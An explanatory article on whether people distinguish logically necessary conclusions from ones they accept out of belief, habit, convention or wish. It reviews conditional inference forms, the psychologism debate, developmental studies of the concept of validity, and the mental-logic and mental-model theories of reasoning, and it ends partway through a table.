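# Natural logic and pure logic: do people separate what must follow from habit, convention and wish?

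## What is the difference between what must follow and what people merely feel follows?

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from what one already knows or assumes. Logicians work out which conclusions follow from which assumptions, while psychologists of reasoning study which conclusions people actually draw, and how. People regularly accept conclusions that do not follow and resist some that do. For several decades, psychologists have run experiments to find out whether people, mainly adults, can tell a conclusion that must be true, given the assumptions, from one that seems right only because of habit, custom, wording or hope.

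*Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) begins with an argument that people regularly accept: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. The paper then replaces roses with humans, which keeps the form of the argument and the truth of its premises but leads to the absurd conclusion that humans are flowers. Both arguments are invalid, because things other than flowers also need water. People accept the first because they already know that its conclusion is true.

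### Truth, validity and counterexamples

An argument's premises are the sentences it starts from, and its conclusion is the sentence drawn from them. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Hanna (*Rationality and Logic*, 2006) describes truth in a valid argument as "necessarily preserved" from premises to conclusion. This relation is called logical necessity. It is what "must" means in "it must follow", and it does not depend on how sure anyone feels.

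Sentences are true or false, while arguments are valid or invalid. "All fish can sing; trout are fish; therefore trout can sing" is valid, though its first premise and its conclusion are false. The rose argument is invalid, though all three of its sentences are true. Validity rules out only the combination of true premises and a false conclusion. A possible case with that combination is a counterexample, and one counterexample shows that an argument is invalid, however many favourable cases there are.

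The rose argument is invalid even though nothing could be a rose without being a flower, because that knowledge comes from botany or from the meaning of the word "rose", not from the premises. Logicians tie validity to form, which here is "all A are B; C are B; therefore C are A". If any choice of terms makes the premises true and the conclusion false, an argument that relies only on that form is invalid. Replacing roses with humans makes the premises true and the conclusion false. One can check a suspicious argument in the same way, by keeping its form and changing the subject to something about which one has no wish to agree.

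### The four conditional forms

"All flowers need water" amounts to "if something is a flower, then it needs water". Sentences of the shape "if p then q" are conditionals, and a large share of the experiments use them. Take "If Anna is at work, her phone is off", with p for "Anna is at work" and q for "her phone is off". The conditional excludes one situation, the one in which she is at work with her phone on. Three cases remain:

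1. Anna is at work and her phone is off (p, q).
2. Anna is not at work and her phone is off (not p, q). She may be at the cinema.
3. Anna is not at work and her phone is on (not p, not q).

A second premise then removes some of these cases, and the argument is valid if the conclusion holds in every case left standing.

| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Cases left | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
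| Modus ponens (MP) | Anna is at work (p) | Her phone is off (q) | 1 | Yes |
| Modus tollens (MT) | Her phone is on (not q) | Anna is not at work (not p) | 3 | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent (AC) | Her phone is off (q) | Anna is at work (p) | 1, 2 | No |
| Denying the antecedent (DA) | Anna is not at work (not p) | Her phone is on (not q) | 2, 3 | No |

Case 2 is the counterexample to both AC and DA, so a person who forgets the cinema will find both convincing. The rose argument is an example of AC, and humans are its case 2 because they need water but are not flowers.

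These mistakes are common. In the studies of abstract material that Kosourikhina and Handley review, people accepted AC at rates of roughly 60 to 70 per cent and DA at roughly 40 to 60 per cent, though they accepted the two valid forms more often. People have no prior beliefs about abstract material, so the familiarity of a conclusion cannot fully explain the mistakes.

Ordinary conditionals can have many interpretations. According to the review *Deductive reasoning* (2010), logicians call their own version "material implication" to avoid confusion. On that version, a conditional is false only when p is true and q is false. Philosophers and psychologists dispute whether this is what "if" means in conversation, but judging the four forms doesn't require settling that. MP and MT are valid as long as the conditional rules out p without q, and AC and DA are invalid as long as it allows q without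 p. Someone who takes the sentence to mean "if, and only if, Anna is at work" also rules out q without p, and on that reading all four forms are valid. Some apparent errors may therefore be valid reasoning from a different interpretation of the sentence.

### Laws of logic and habits of thought

Immanuel Kant separated pure logic from applied logic in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He held that pure logic sets aside the senses, imagination, memory, "the force of habit" and inclination, and takes nothing from psychology. Applied logic covers attention and what impedes it, the source of error, doubt and conviction. Because applied logic depends on experience, Kant denied that it could ever be a demonstrated science. He thought pure logic stood to applied logic as pure ethics stands to the study of virtue in people with feelings and passions.

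In his lecture manual *Logic*, which appeared in English in 1819, Kant rejected the phrase "natural logic". He considered the natural logic of common sense a branch of anthropology, not logic, because it concerned rules that people follow without being able to state them, just as a man who has never studied grammar still speaks according to one. Logic proper, he wrote, is about "not how we think, but how we are to think".

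By the late nineteenth century many German-speaking philosophers doubted the separation. They held that logic is part of psychology or rests on it, a position their opponents named psychologism. The dispute was most intense between 1890 and 1914, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007). One argument for psychologism was that the test of logical truth is a feeling of self-evidence, and because a feeling is a mental experience, logic is about a mental experience and belongs to psychology.

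Gottlob Frege, the German logician and mathematician, answered that psychologism confuses being true with being taken to be true. Psychological laws state when people accept a judgement or an inference, not when the judgement is true or the inference valid. A rule derived from such laws could only require people to keep their present habits of thought; it could not be used to judge those habits. Frege especially criticised Benno Erdmann, a logician who identified truth with general agreement. If acceptance by most people made a form valid, AC would be valid on the figures reported, even though it can lead from true premises to the false conclusion that humans are flowers.

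Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, argued at length that the laws of logic are not psychological laws in the *Prolegomena to Pure Logic* (1900), the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (English edition, 2001). He held that psychological laws are vague and, because researchers reach them by induction from experience, at best probable, whereas the laws of logic are exact and certain. From "all A are B" and "all B are C" it follows that all A are C, not merely that this is likely. He also argued that if the laws of the syllogism governed how people actually think, nobody would ever commit a fallacy. Against the argument from self-evidence, he replied that when one person finds a claim self-evident and another finds its denial self-evident, one of them is wrong, so a claim's truth does not depend on anyone's feeling that it is self-evident.

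Not everyone accepted these arguments. The philosopher Moritz Schlick replied to the argument from exactness that inferences are products of mental processes, so if logic is exact, some psychological laws are exact too. To assume that they are all vague, he argued, is to beg the question. The Dutch psychologist Gerardus Heymans denied that fallacies break the laws of the syllogism. He thought that people who commit them misunderstand the premises or grasp them unclearly, then infer correctly from there, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who believed in real lapses of inference. A century later, Hanna agrees that psychologism is false but holds that rational animals construct logic by means of an inborn capacity, so logic and psychology are still essentially linked.

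Psychologists can run experiments on reasoning without settling all this, but they do need Frege's distinction, because a standard of correctness drawn from the participants' own answers could never reveal a widespread error. Heymans's claim is largely a factual one about where mistakes come from, so experiments are a better way to examine it than reading.

### Two senses of "natural logic"

Psychologists later used the phrase "natural logic", which Kant had rejected, with a new meaning. In 1978 Martin Braine, a psychologist at New York University, published an article on the relation between "the natural logic of reasoning" and standard logic. He proposed that people who understand words such as "if", "all" and "not" thereby have a set of inference rules, which are related to the rules in logic textbooks but not identical to them.

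The older and broader sense of "natural logic" covers whatever people do when they draw conclusions without training, well or badly, by rule or by guesswork. In Braine's sense, natural logic is a particular set of valid rules that he thought people use in part of that activity. Pure logic studies what follows from what, whatever anyone believes or wants. Natural logic in Braine's sense agrees with pure logic almost by definition, but whether it does in the broad sense is unknown until somebody collects data. Braine's theory now usually goes by the name of mental logic, which leaves "natural logic" free for the broad sense.

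The linguist Seuren (2006) takes an intermediate position. In *The Natural Logic of Language and Cognition*, he tries to explain why untrained intuitions differ from standard logic. He restricts set theory to what he considers natural for human minds, and from this restricted theory he derives a logic in which "no" is a basic term and differs from "not some". If he is right, some departures from standard logic follow a system of their own.

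### How experimenters separate the sources

A feeling that something follows can come from logical necessity, but it can also come from other sources. Theodor Lipps, a leading defender of psychologism whom Husserl quotes at length, already contrasted thinking under the influence of "custom, tradition, inclination and aversion" with thinking free of it. Defenders and critics of psychologism therefore at least agreed that there was a distinction to draw.

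The rose argument is appealing because people already believe its conclusion. Surface cues can also make a conclusion seem to follow. A person may accept "if p then q; q; so p" because the parts of the conclusion match parts of the premises and nothing is negated. Another source is convention, or what people usually mean or do. A parent who promises "if you tidy your room, you can watch a film" has not strictly said what happens otherwise, but children know, and a child who concludes "no tidying, no film" has committed DA on good social grounds. The last source is wish. A patient reasons that if the treatment is working, the fever will drop; the fever has dropped; so the treatment is working. This is AC again, and a patient who wants the treatment to work has little reason to consider that the fever may have dropped by itself.

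In everyday life these sources usually push the same way as validity, and then a correct answer reveals nothing about what produced it. Experimenters therefore vary validity and one other source independently. With belief as the other source, the design has four cells:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All things that need water are flowers. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All things that need water are flowers. Humans need water. So humans are flowers. |
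| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All flowers need water. Humans need water. So humans are flowers. |

The arguments in each column share a conclusion, and the two rows differ only in the order of the terms in the first premise. The valid arguments here have a false premise. In the top right cell this is unavoidable, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. Experimenters therefore usually instruct participants to suppose that the premises are true and to judge only whether the conclusion must then be true.

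Someone who went purely by logic would accept both arguments in the top row and neither in the bottom row, while someone who went purely by belief would accept the left column and reject the right. They would differ only on the top right and bottom left cells, the conflict cells. The gap in acceptance between the rows measures sensitivity to validity, and the gap between the columns measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Participants generally show some of both. The same grid works for the other sources if the columns stand for, say, matching and non-matching wording, or welcome and unwelcome conclusions.

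The design separates validity from belief, but a third factor can vary with validity unnoticed. Suppose the valid items are "if p then q; p; so q" and the invalid ones "if p then q; p; so not q". A participant with no grasp of logic who accepts any conclusion that matches the premises would get every item right. AC helps because its conclusion matches but the argument is invalid. AC also complicates the labels on the cells, as Kosourikhina and Handley point out. Under the usual labels, belief conflicts with logic in the rose argument but not in the argument about humans. For a person to whom AC feels valid, the conflict is in the argument about humans instead.

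## Do people have the idea of logical necessity, and can they tell it from fact and custom?

A person can reason correctly without any idea of what makes the reasoning correct, just as Kant's speaker can talk correctly without having studied grammar. Someone might accept valid arguments and reject invalid ones without ever thinking that a conclusion must be true. The four-cell design cannot detect whether people have this idea of necessity, because it records only which arguments they accept.

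Some psychologists have therefore tested the idea of logical necessity itself. They ask people to group arguments and explain the grouping, to rate how sure they are of an answer, or to decide whether a claim needs checking against the world. Most participants are children, because the difference between having the skill and having the idea is easiest to see in them, but two of the main studies also tested college students.

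### Reasoning without the concept

Young children can deduce. Hawkins, Pea and colleagues (1984), in *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, gave four- and five-year-olds short verbal problems, some of them about imaginary creatures. For example, if pogs wear blue boots and Tom is a pog, does Tom wear blue boots? The children knew nothing about pogs, so they had to reason from the premises. They answered about 73 per cent of the problems about imaginary creatures correctly, as Galotti, Komatsu and Voelz (1997) report in *Children's Differential Performance on Deductive and Inductive Syllogisms*. They got 94 per cent right when the premises agreed with what they already knew, but only 13 per cent when the premises contradicted it (glasses bounce, everything that bounces is made of rubber, so are glasses made of rubber?). Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would give about half right, so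 at 13 per cent the children were answering from what they already knew.

The setting changes this a good deal. Children who got the imaginary problems first did better overall, perhaps because that order prompted them to set aside what they knew. Six-year-olds who hear "all cats bark" and "Rex is a cat" in a game of make-believe conclude, more often than chance would predict, that Rex barks. Amsel and Moshman (2015) cite that result in an encyclopedia article, *Logical and Hypothetical Reasoning in Adolescence, Development of*. They add that people can make an inference correctly without understanding why it is justified. They call this understanding metalogical knowledge, which is explicit knowledge of what justifies an inference and of logical truths as necessary, unlike empirical truths, which people learn by observation.

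In 1982 Moshman and a co-author, Timmons, proposed that this knowledge develops in three stages:

1. Children reason in accord with logic without grasping that the conclusion has to be true. They can put blocks in order of size, or work out that A is longer than C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C.
2. Children tell conclusions that must be true from conclusions that are merely likely or that people conventionally accept. They do so only with premises they find true or reasonable.
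3. People think about the form of an argument as such. They can then see that an argument with absurd premises may be valid, and that an argument made up of true sentences may not be.

On this model, children reach each stage by reflecting on the one before, so they become able to think about what they could at first only do. The evidence for the earlier stages was already fair in the 1980s. Preschoolers could deduce, and the ability to tell necessary conclusions from merely plausible ones seemed to begin at about six. Almost nobody had studied whether, or when, people come to think about logical form.

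### Sorting seven arguments

*Development of the Concept of Inferential Validity* (Moshman and Franks, 1986) tests this with seven arguments, one for each possible combination of true or false premises, a true or false conclusion, and valid or invalid inference. The eighth combination is impossible, because a valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion.

| | Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Valid? |
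|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elephants are bigger than dogs; dogs are bigger than mice; so elephants are bigger than mice. | Both true | True | Yes |
| 2 | Adults are older than babies; children are older than babies; so adults are older than children. | Both true | True | No |
| 3 | Dogs are bigger than mice; elephants are bigger than mice; so dogs are bigger than elephants. | Both true | False | No |
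| 4 | Dogs are bigger than elephants; elephants are bigger than mice; so dogs are bigger than mice. | One false | True | Yes |
| 5 | Babies are older than adults; babies are older than children; so adults are older than children. | Both false | True | No |
| 6 | Mice are bigger than dogs; mice are bigger than elephants; so dogs are bigger than elephants. | Both false | False | No |
| 7 | Elephants are either animals or plants; elephants are not animals; so elephants are plants. | One false | False | Yes |

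Moshman and Franks used easy arguments because they wanted to know whether people had the idea of validity, and a hard argument would have tested something else. They gave the seventh argument a different form so that nobody could pick out the valid ones just by noticing that they looked alike.

The participants were 20 fourth graders (average age nine years and eight months), 20 seventh graders (average age thirteen) and 41 undergraduates in Nebraska who had never taken a logic course. They saw three arguments at a time, looked for as many ways as possible in which two were similar and one was different, and gave a reason for each. Among arguments 1, 2 and 3, argument 1 differs from the others in validity, argument 3 in the truth of its conclusion, and argument 2 in its subject, which is people rather than animals. The participants then sorted all seven arguments into groups and finally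 ranked them from "most logical" to "least logical".

Unlike the students, the children had help from an interviewer, who let them move cards around, asked follow-up questions, and laid out any division of three cards that a child had missed, including the division by validity. A child who could then explain that division got full credit.

| Used validity to... | Fourth grade | Seventh grade | College |
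|---|---|---|---|
| sort at least one set of three | 0% | 35% | 78% |
| sort all seven | 0% | 20% | 46% |
| rank the three valid arguments as most logical | 0% | 35% | 61% |
| do any of these | 0% | 45% | 85% |

No fourth grader could make sense of the division by validity, even when the cards were already laid out that way. The seventh graders ranged from some who behaved just like the fourth graders to others who matched the best college students.

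Of the 41 college students, 25 ranked the three valid arguments above the other four. Someone ranking at random would do this less than 3 per cent of the time, since there are 35 ways to choose three arguments out of seven. Ten of the other 16 students gave first place to arguments 1 and 2, the only two in which every statement is true, although argument 2 is invalid. Most of the 16 explained their ranking by truth, or by some mixture of truth and validity.

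Probably fewer than two adults in five lacked a concept of validity, because "logical" in everyday speech can also mean sensible, and a student who put the sensible arguments first may have understood the word perfectly well. The figure of 85 per cent overstates how many had the concept, because it counts anyone who used validity even once in five opportunities. The idea of validity also doesn't replace the idea of truth. About two thirds of the students sorted at least one set of three by truth, roughly the same proportion as among the children.

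### Explaining validity to people, and correcting them

The fourth graders' result of zero could mean that they lacked the concept, had it but didn't think of using it, or had it but couldn't apply it to these kinds of argument. Moshman and Franks ran two further experiments with new participants to decide between these explanations.

In one study, researchers defined validity, worked through examples in which it differed from truth, and asked 56 children and students to label 40 short arguments as valid or invalid. The arguments took five simple forms. Some had true content, some false ("all horses are fish; Blacky is a horse; so Blacky is a fish") and some meaningless content about things like blorks. Eleven per cent of the fourth graders, 67 per cent of the seventh graders and 80 per cent of the college students labelled at least 90 per cent of the arguments correctly.

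The fourth graders could handle the easy forms and still fail to judge whether an argument was valid. On a separate task, where they only had to choose the better of two conclusions for a set of premises, they averaged 9.6 out of 10.

Most of the fourth graders did not judge by truth alone. Moshman and Franks looked at the 12 arguments in which truth and validity conflict, on which a child judging purely by truth would score zero. Two of the 18 fourth graders came close to zero, two scored 11 or 12, and the rest fell in between. Ten of the 18 did better when truth and validity agreed, and one did better when they conflicted. With meaningless content, where truth cannot help or hinder, 17 of the 18 got more than half right. Moshman and Franks concluded that nine- and ten-year-olds respond to the form of an argument without thinking about it explicitly, and so let truth influence their judgements.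 Truth made no consistent difference among the older participants. Three college students did better when truth and validity agreed, and seven did better when they conflicted.

In the last experiment the participants sorted the same 40 arguments one at a time, and the experimenter told them after each whether they were right. Half had heard the explanation of validity. The other half were told only that there was a rule to discover. Moshman and Franks counted participants as successful if they got 90 per cent right overall, or over the last 20 or the last 10. By this standard, 10 per cent of the fourth graders, 75 per cent of the seventh graders and 90 per cent of the college students succeeded. College students who had no explanation still averaged 36 correct out of 40, so they could have spent only a few arguments learning the rule. They seem to have already had the concept of validity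 and needed only a hint that it was the one to use.

Moshman and Franks inferred that the concept of validity emerges fairly suddenly between the ages of ten and twelve, and that people then spend years getting better at using it unprompted. The suddenness is partly a guess, since they tested almost nobody between ten and a half and twelve. They concede that no experiment can prove that a child lacks a concept, because an easier task may bring it out. But they say the easier task must still test validity. If every argument had the same form and neutral content, a child could succeed by some rule of thumb.

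In the two later experiments, the adults didn't have to explain their answers, and the invalid arguments gave their conclusions little or no support. For example, the premises of "Cars have motors; trucks have motors; therefore, trucks and buses have motors" contain no information about buses. A student with no notion of necessity would sort the cards in the same way by judging only how strongly the premises support the conclusion. The sorting task in the first experiment is better evidence that people have the idea of necessity, because students got credit only if they explained that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

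All these adults were also American undergraduates, which matters because the task depends on a willingness to reason from whatever premises a stranger supplies. Amsel and Moshman retell an interview by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria with a farmer in rural Uzbekistan. Luria told him that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. The farmer answered that there are different sorts of bears, that he had not seen any others, and finally: "We always speak only of what we see." He was reasoning from a general rule of his own, which he applied correctly to bears he had never seen, though his answer can also be read as a failure to grasp that Luria's premises settle the question. Amsel and Moshman suspect that people develop metalogical knowledge only where their culture and schooling give them a use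 for it.

### What must be so and what is merely likely

Moshman and Timmons's model predicts that children will notice the difference between a certain conclusion and a likely one before they can think about logical form. Galotti and colleagues tested 66 children, from kindergarten to sixth grade, with pairs of problems about invented animals. In the deductive version, all shakdees have three eyes, Myro is a shakdee, and the question is whether Myro has three eyes. In the inductive version, Myro is a shakdee with three eyes, and the question is whether all shakdees have three. The premises settle the deductive question but leave the inductive one open, though "yes" is a tempting answer to it. After each answer, the children showed how sure they were by pointing to one of five dots between a picture of a child celebrating and a picture of a child shrugging.

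By fourth grade, the children answered the deductive problems faster and with more confidence. In a second experiment, children in grades two to five also gave different kinds of reasons for the two kinds of problem. So children the same age as those who failed to sort arguments by validity in Nebraska did treat the two kinds of inference differently, much as the model predicts.

The difference was small, though. Across all ages, the average rating was 4.17 out of 5 for deductive problems and 3.87 for inductive ones, so the children were rather sure of answers that the premises could not establish. Confidence is also different from a sense of necessity. The experimenter explained the scale by telling the children that they would know their own birthday but would have to guess hers. Children can be certain of their birthday even though it could easily have been another day, so a child may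 give a deduction the top rating because it feels known, without thinking that it must be true.

Giving a counterexample is better evidence that someone grasps logical necessity than rating an argument. *Development and necessary norms of reasoning* (2014) defines logical reasoning, at its simplest, as the ability to understand both that modus ponens (MP) is certain and that affirming the consequent (AC) is not. Six- and seven-year-olds can do this when alternatives come easily to mind. Told that if an animal is a dog then it has four legs, and that some animal has four legs, they refuse to conclude that it is a dog and explain that cats have four legs too. This is the same method as replacing roses with humans, though these children are several years too young to sort arguments by validity. They succeed because they already know about cats, but when no alternative comes to mind, even educated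 adults find the task hard, because they have to think of other causes while ignoring possible exceptions to the rule.

Shapiro and O'Brien (1970), in *Logical Thinking in Children Ages Six Through Thirteen*, found that children had little difficulty recognising a logically necessary conclusion, but that testing whether a conclusion was necessary was substantially harder for them at every age from six to thirteen.

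### Claims that need no checking

Some sentences are true or false whatever the world is like. "It is raining or it is not raining" is a tautology, true in every possible case, and "it is raining and it is not raining" is a contradiction, false in every case. Anyone who can tell logic from fact should see that they can judge both sentences without checking the weather.

Osherson and Markman (1974), in *Language and the ability to evaluate contradictions and tautologies*, found that children have trouble evaluating both kinds of sentence. They attributed only part of this trouble to the words "and", "or" and "not", and argued that children must also see that such a sentence is true or false because of its linguistic form. This requires examining language as an object, apart from the things it refers to. Osherson and Markman thought this ability was necessary but not sufficient for a correct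 evaluation, and their two experiments supported this view.

In *Developmental Differences in Young Children's Solutions of Logical vs. Empirical Problems*, Morris and Sloutsky (1999) measured directly whether children wanted to check predictions. They built a board called the Tautology Machine, in which a ball dropped through a chute lands on red or green. An imaginary character called ZZ made predictions. Some were tautologies or contradictions about where the ball would land, and others were ordinary predictions about the ball and about whether a book would be open or closed. The children judged each prediction true, false or impossible to tell, and the experimenter then asked whether they needed to drop the ball.

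Preschoolers and third graders asked to check the logical predictions by dropping the ball about as often as they asked to check the ordinary ones. Sixth graders, with an average age of 11.7, asked to check the logical ones much less often. They asked to check the ordinary predictions more often than the younger children did, so they were not simply less curious. The change appears at about the age at which Moshman and Franks placed the development of the concept of validity, even though this task doesn't involve arguments.

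When the younger children made mistakes, they tended to drop the second half of a prediction, treating "the ball will land on red and it will not land on red" as if it were "the ball will land on red". Poor memory does not explain this, because most of them could repeat the whole prediction, and they were most accurate at repeating the forms they cut most often. Morris and Sloutsky suggest that young children assume a statement describes exactly one possible state of affairs. If so, the request to drop the ball is reasonable, because a child who has turned the contradiction into a plain prediction does need to see where the ball lands. The error would then lie in working out which possibilities a sentence covers, before any question of logic or fact arises.

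Even four-year-olds notice some contradictions. In a study described in a British Psychological Society summary, they detected logical inconsistencies in what people said in conversation but missed them when the same kind of claim came from a book. One such claim was that somebody had seen a ball that was both the biggest and the smallest ever. The researchers suggested that children listen more critically to a speaker, whose word they may have reason to doubt.

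### What cannot happen and what one must not do

Custom is harder to separate from necessity than fact is, partly because people use the same words for both. They say that objects *have to* obey gravity and that children *have to* obey their parents. Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, tested whether people keep the two senses apart. They told 80 children between three and ten, and 101 adults, eight short stories about somebody with a problem, each with five possible solutions. Melissa, who doesn't want to go to school, might snap her fingers and make it Saturday (impossible), bring her mother along to every class (improbable), go in her pyjamas (unconventional), lie that the school is closed (immoral) or arrange a treat for afterwards (ordinary). Participants judged whether each event could happen in real life for half of the stories, and whether it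 would be okay to do for the other half.

| Share judged possible in real life | Children under 6 | Children over 6 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible events | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Improbable events | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Unconventional events | 56% | 91% | 97% |
| Immoral events | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The younger children denied nearly half the time that a person could tell a lie or wear pyjamas to school. They also judged about half of the impossible acts to be wrong. They had no such trouble with ordinary events, so they understood the questions well enough to separate the normal from the abnormal, but they did not clearly distinguish between kinds of abnormal event. Shtulman and Phillips ran the study again with 74 children and 78 adults to check whether the children had taken "could happen" to mean "is normal". This time they asked whether an event would take magic and whether a person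 could get punished for it. The results were much the same.

Adults almost never judged forbidden acts impossible, but they did call about a third of the impossible acts wrong. Shtulman and Phillips think these adults probably disapproved of avoiding the problem rather than of the magic, since a girl who snaps her fingers to skip school is dodging her problem. They also cite an experiment in which adults under severe time pressure tended to call immoral events impossible. In another study they cite, college-educated adults who judged extraordinary physical events possible were more inclined to judge strange acts permissible. Adults do distinguish the impossible from the forbidden, but applying the distinction seems to take some effort.

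None of these events was logically impossible, so the study compares custom only with the laws of nature. Komatsu and Galotti (1986), in *Children's Reasoning about Social, Physical, and Logical Regularities*, also included logic, and Shtulman and Phillips cite their work as evidence that children's difficulty depends on the context in which they are asked. The three-way comparison matters because a physical law and a logical one can feel equally unbreakable. People had to learn about walls and bodies to know that a person cannot walk through a wall, but if Tom is a pog and all pogs wear blue boots, it follows without any knowledge of the world that Tom wears blue boots.

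Adults may be able to tell logic from custom without believing that logic is more than custom. Related research examines what people take to be objective. Kuhn, Cheney and Weinstock (2000) proposed that people first treat knowledge as wholly objective, then as a matter of opinion, and finally combine the two views. They found that people tend to shift to the second view first for personal taste, then for aesthetic judgements, then for values and last for claims about truth, and that people reach the final combination in the reverse order. Logic was not one of these four domains, and people's views of factual truth may be a poor guide to their views of logic, since someone can hold that facts are objective and still suppose that the rules for reasoning about them are a convention, like the rules of chess.

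## Which inferences do untrained adults make reliably, and what produces them?

An adult can understand that some conclusions must follow and still misjudge which ones do. How often this happens depends on the form of the argument. With neutral material such as letters or invented categories, nearly everyone accepts modus ponens (MP), and roughly three people in four accept modus tollens (MT). Fewer accept the two invalid forms, affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA), but often at least half still do. Braithwaite and Rafferty, in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, describe this order as robust for abstract material, with AC and DA accepted at about the same rate.

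Some arguments without "if" are as easy as MP. According to Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Against logical form*, nearly everyone who hears that the government subsidised a bank or the bank went broke, and that it didn't go broke, concludes that the government subsidised it. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought in the third century BC that even a dog could make this inference when it follows a scent to a fork, finds no scent on one branch and takes the other. O'Brien (2014), in *Conditionals and disjunctions in mental-logic theory*, adds that preschoolers make the same inference in the game where an adult hides a coin in one hand.

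Modus tollens (MT) is a good test for theories of reasoning because it is as valid as modus ponens (MP) and uses the same conditional, yet far fewer people draw it. People accept it only a little more often than affirming the consequent (AC), which is invalid. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, which differ over what goes on in the mind of someone who hears that if Anna is at work her phone is off, and that her phone is on.

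### Mental logic: rules and short proofs

Martin Braine and David O'Brien did not copy their rules from logic textbooks. They looked for inferences that people make almost without error, that appear early in childhood, and that people of every language, culture and level of schooling can draw. Their rules include these:

- From "p or q" and "not p", conclude q.
- From "not both p and q" and p, conclude not q.
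- From "if p then q" and p, conclude q (this is MP).
- To establish "if p then q", suppose p for the sake of argument. If q then follows, conclude "if p then q".

On their theory, everyone has a basic routine that applies such rules whenever the premises fit. People may also have strategies that go beyond the routine, such as supposing something in order to refute it. University students commonly have these strategies, but not everybody does.

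MT is not among the basic rules. O'Brien explains that he and Braine left it out because people do not accept it consistently. Somebody who lacks a rule for MT has to prove it:

1. If Anna is at work, her phone is off (premise).
2. Her phone is not off (premise).
3. Suppose that Anna is at work.
4. Then her phone is off (MP, from 1 and 3).
5. So her phone is both off and not off (from 2 and 4).
6. That is impossible, so Anna is not at work.

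The last step is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which lets the reasoner deny any supposition that leads to a contradiction. MP takes one step, while MT takes four, and nothing in the premises prompts the reasoner to make the supposition in line 3. Oaksford and Chater (2003) report that Lance Rips, who developed another theory of mental rules, explains the gap between MP and MT in the same way.

The theory breaks a problem into steps, so it can predict how hard the problem will be. In the early 1980s, Braine, Brian Reiser and Barbara Rumain asked students to rate the difficulty of many short problems. They used the ratings to estimate how much difficulty each rule adds, then predicted a problem's rating by adding up the estimates for the steps in its proof. The predictions fitted well, but this evidence is indirect. A problem that needs more steps often has more words to read, and a difficulty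 rating doesn't show which steps a person took.

The order in which people draw conclusions is better evidence of how they reason. In *Propositional reasoning by mental models?*, O'Brien, Braine and Yang (1994) asked college students to write down everything they could infer from sets of premises, in the order they inferred it. One set was: N or P; not N; if P then H; if H then Z; not both Z and S. Almost all the students wrote P, then H, then Z, then "not S". Each conclusion supplies what the next rule needs. Almost all of them wrote the same sequence when the premises were reversed, as the theory predicts, because no rule can apply until the reader has reached both "not N" and "N or P".

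Mental logic also explains why the word "or" can make MT easy. "Either Anna is not at work or her phone is off" rules out the same case as "If Anna is at work, her phone is off", which is that she is at work with her phone on. If her phone is on, the rule for "or" gives the conclusion that she is not at work in a single step. O'Brien uses this difference to explain a 2012 experiment by In-Mao Liu and Ting-Hsi Chou, who compared matched problems with "if" and "or". People rated MP and MT differently when the main premise used "if", but not when it used "or".

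### Where the rules leave textbook logic

Textbook logic defines its conditional, material implication, by a truth table. Under this definition, a conditional is true whenever its if-clause is false, whatever comes after "then". O'Brien's example is a sentence saying that if 4 is a prime number, then the Queen of Scotland wrote his article. Because 4 is not prime, the sentence counts as true under this definition.

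Braine and O'Brien hold that what "if" means to people lies in the inferences it permits, not in a truth table. To test "if p then q", a person adds p to what is already known and works out what follows. The conditional is true if q follows and false if "not q" follows. Suppose we know only that Anna does not own both a cat and a dog, and someone asks whether "if Anna owns a cat, she owns a dog" is true. A person following this procedure supposes that she has a cat, infers that she has no dog, and answers that the conditional is false. In textbook logic the question is still open, because the conditional would be true if Anna had no cat.

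Braine, Reiser and Rumain found in 1984 that college students' judgements agreed with the mental-logic procedure, and O'Brien and colleagues later found the same with schoolchildren. The theory also differs from textbook logic in how it treats suppositions. In textbook logic, someone who knows that 4 is not prime can suppose that it is, reach a contradiction, and derive any sentence from it. Braine and O'Brien prevent this with a rule that someone trying to establish a conditional may not use anything incompatible with its if-clause.

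The theory explains AC and DA less well. No rule produces them, so Braine and O'Brien have to trace them to something else, such as people hearing "if" as "if and only if". They have some evidence for this from children. Younger children give more correct answers to MT than older children do, which would be odd if MT always required a four-step proof. Braine and O'Brien think the younger children hear "if" this way, which makes MT easy, and grow out of it. If so, many correct answers to MT involve no proof.

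Rule theories also need a way to limit the conclusions their rules produce. *Deductive reasoning* points out that a single premise validly implies endless conclusions, most of them pointless. "Anna is at work", for example, implies "Anna is at work and Anna is at work". Nobody draws the pointless ones, and people often sensibly answer that nothing follows, though in logic something always does. Braine and O'Brien's routine partly meets this objection by restricting when each rule applies, but the restrictions come from psychology, since logic treats all valid conclusions alike.

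### Mental models: picturing the cases

Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne think people can reason validly without rules of inference. On their theory, someone who understands a sentence builds mental models, each of which represents one way things could be if the sentence is true. A conclusion seems to follow if it holds in every model of the premises, and people make errors when they leave a model out.

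The theory separates quick intuition from slower deliberation. Intuition doesn't use working memory, the limited store that holds what people are thinking about, so it builds only one model. Deliberation can look for others. For "if Anna is at work, her phone is off", the first model has her at work with her phone off. That is enough for MP. In MT, a person relying on intuition learns that her phone is on, which rules out their only model. Braithwaite and Rafferty explain that such a person might guess or reject the inference. To get MT right, one must also think of Anna being away from work, with her phone either off or on. Since her phone is on, the only case left is the one in which she is away from work with her phone on.

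Johnson-Laird reports that when children list the cases a conditional allows, the youngest tend to list only the one in which both parts are true. Older children add the case in which both are false, and adolescents and adults list all three. Which arguments seem valid depends on how many of these cases a person considers:

| Cases the person considers | Forms that then seem valid |
|---|---|
| At work, phone off | MP, AC |
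| At work, phone off; not at work, phone on | MP, MT, AC, DA |
| Both of these, and not at work, phone off | MP, MT |

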